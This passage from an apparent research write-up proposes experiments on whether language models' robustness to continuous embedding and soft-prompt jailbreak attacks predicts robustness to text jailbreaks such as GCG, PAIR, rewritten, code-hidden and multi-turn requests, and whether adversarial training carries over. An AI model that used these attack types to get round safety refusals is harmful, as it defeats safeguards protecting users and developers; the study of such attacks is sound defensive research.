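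If an unlimited soft prompt breaks every model, it can't show which of them is easier to jailbreak with text. The smallest radius at which the attack succeeds, or the loss after a fixed number of steps, is more likely to predict this.

### Testing the carry-over on current large models

Most of these experiments used models with eight billion weights or fewer, many of them from 2023 and 2024. *MixAT* went up to Qwen2.5-32B. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute for models of 70 billion weights or more, and Che and colleagues used only versions of one eight-billion-weight model. Extrapolating from size would be risky. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (October 2026) compared seven models and found that size did not predict robustness, and that the models' ranking depended on how success was measured.

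To test whether robustness to continuous attacks predicts robustness to text attacks, researchers would need a few dozen current open-weight models from different developers, since checkpoints of one model are too alike. If the true correlation between the two were 0.5, they would need about 29 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting it. Before running any text attacks, they should record the smallest radius at which the embedding attack breaks each model and use it to predict the results. The text attacks should include rewritten requests, requests hidden in code and conversations over several turns, because a model that resists suffixes may still fail against these. The embedding attack adds something only if its predictions are better than those from a quick text attack such as BEAST.

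Researchers could test separately whether continuous training helps, using fewer models. They could train two copies of a large current model on the same harmful and harmless examples, using embedding or latent attacks for only one copy. They would then adjust the copies until both refused the same share of harmless requests with the chat template on, and attack each copy with new text prompts written or optimised against it. People would have to check a sample of the judge's verdicts on each copy. If the copy trained under attack resisted GCG better than the other but fell to PAIR just as often, as Llama 3 did in *MixAT*, the robustness gained from continuous training would carry over to suffixes but not to rewording.
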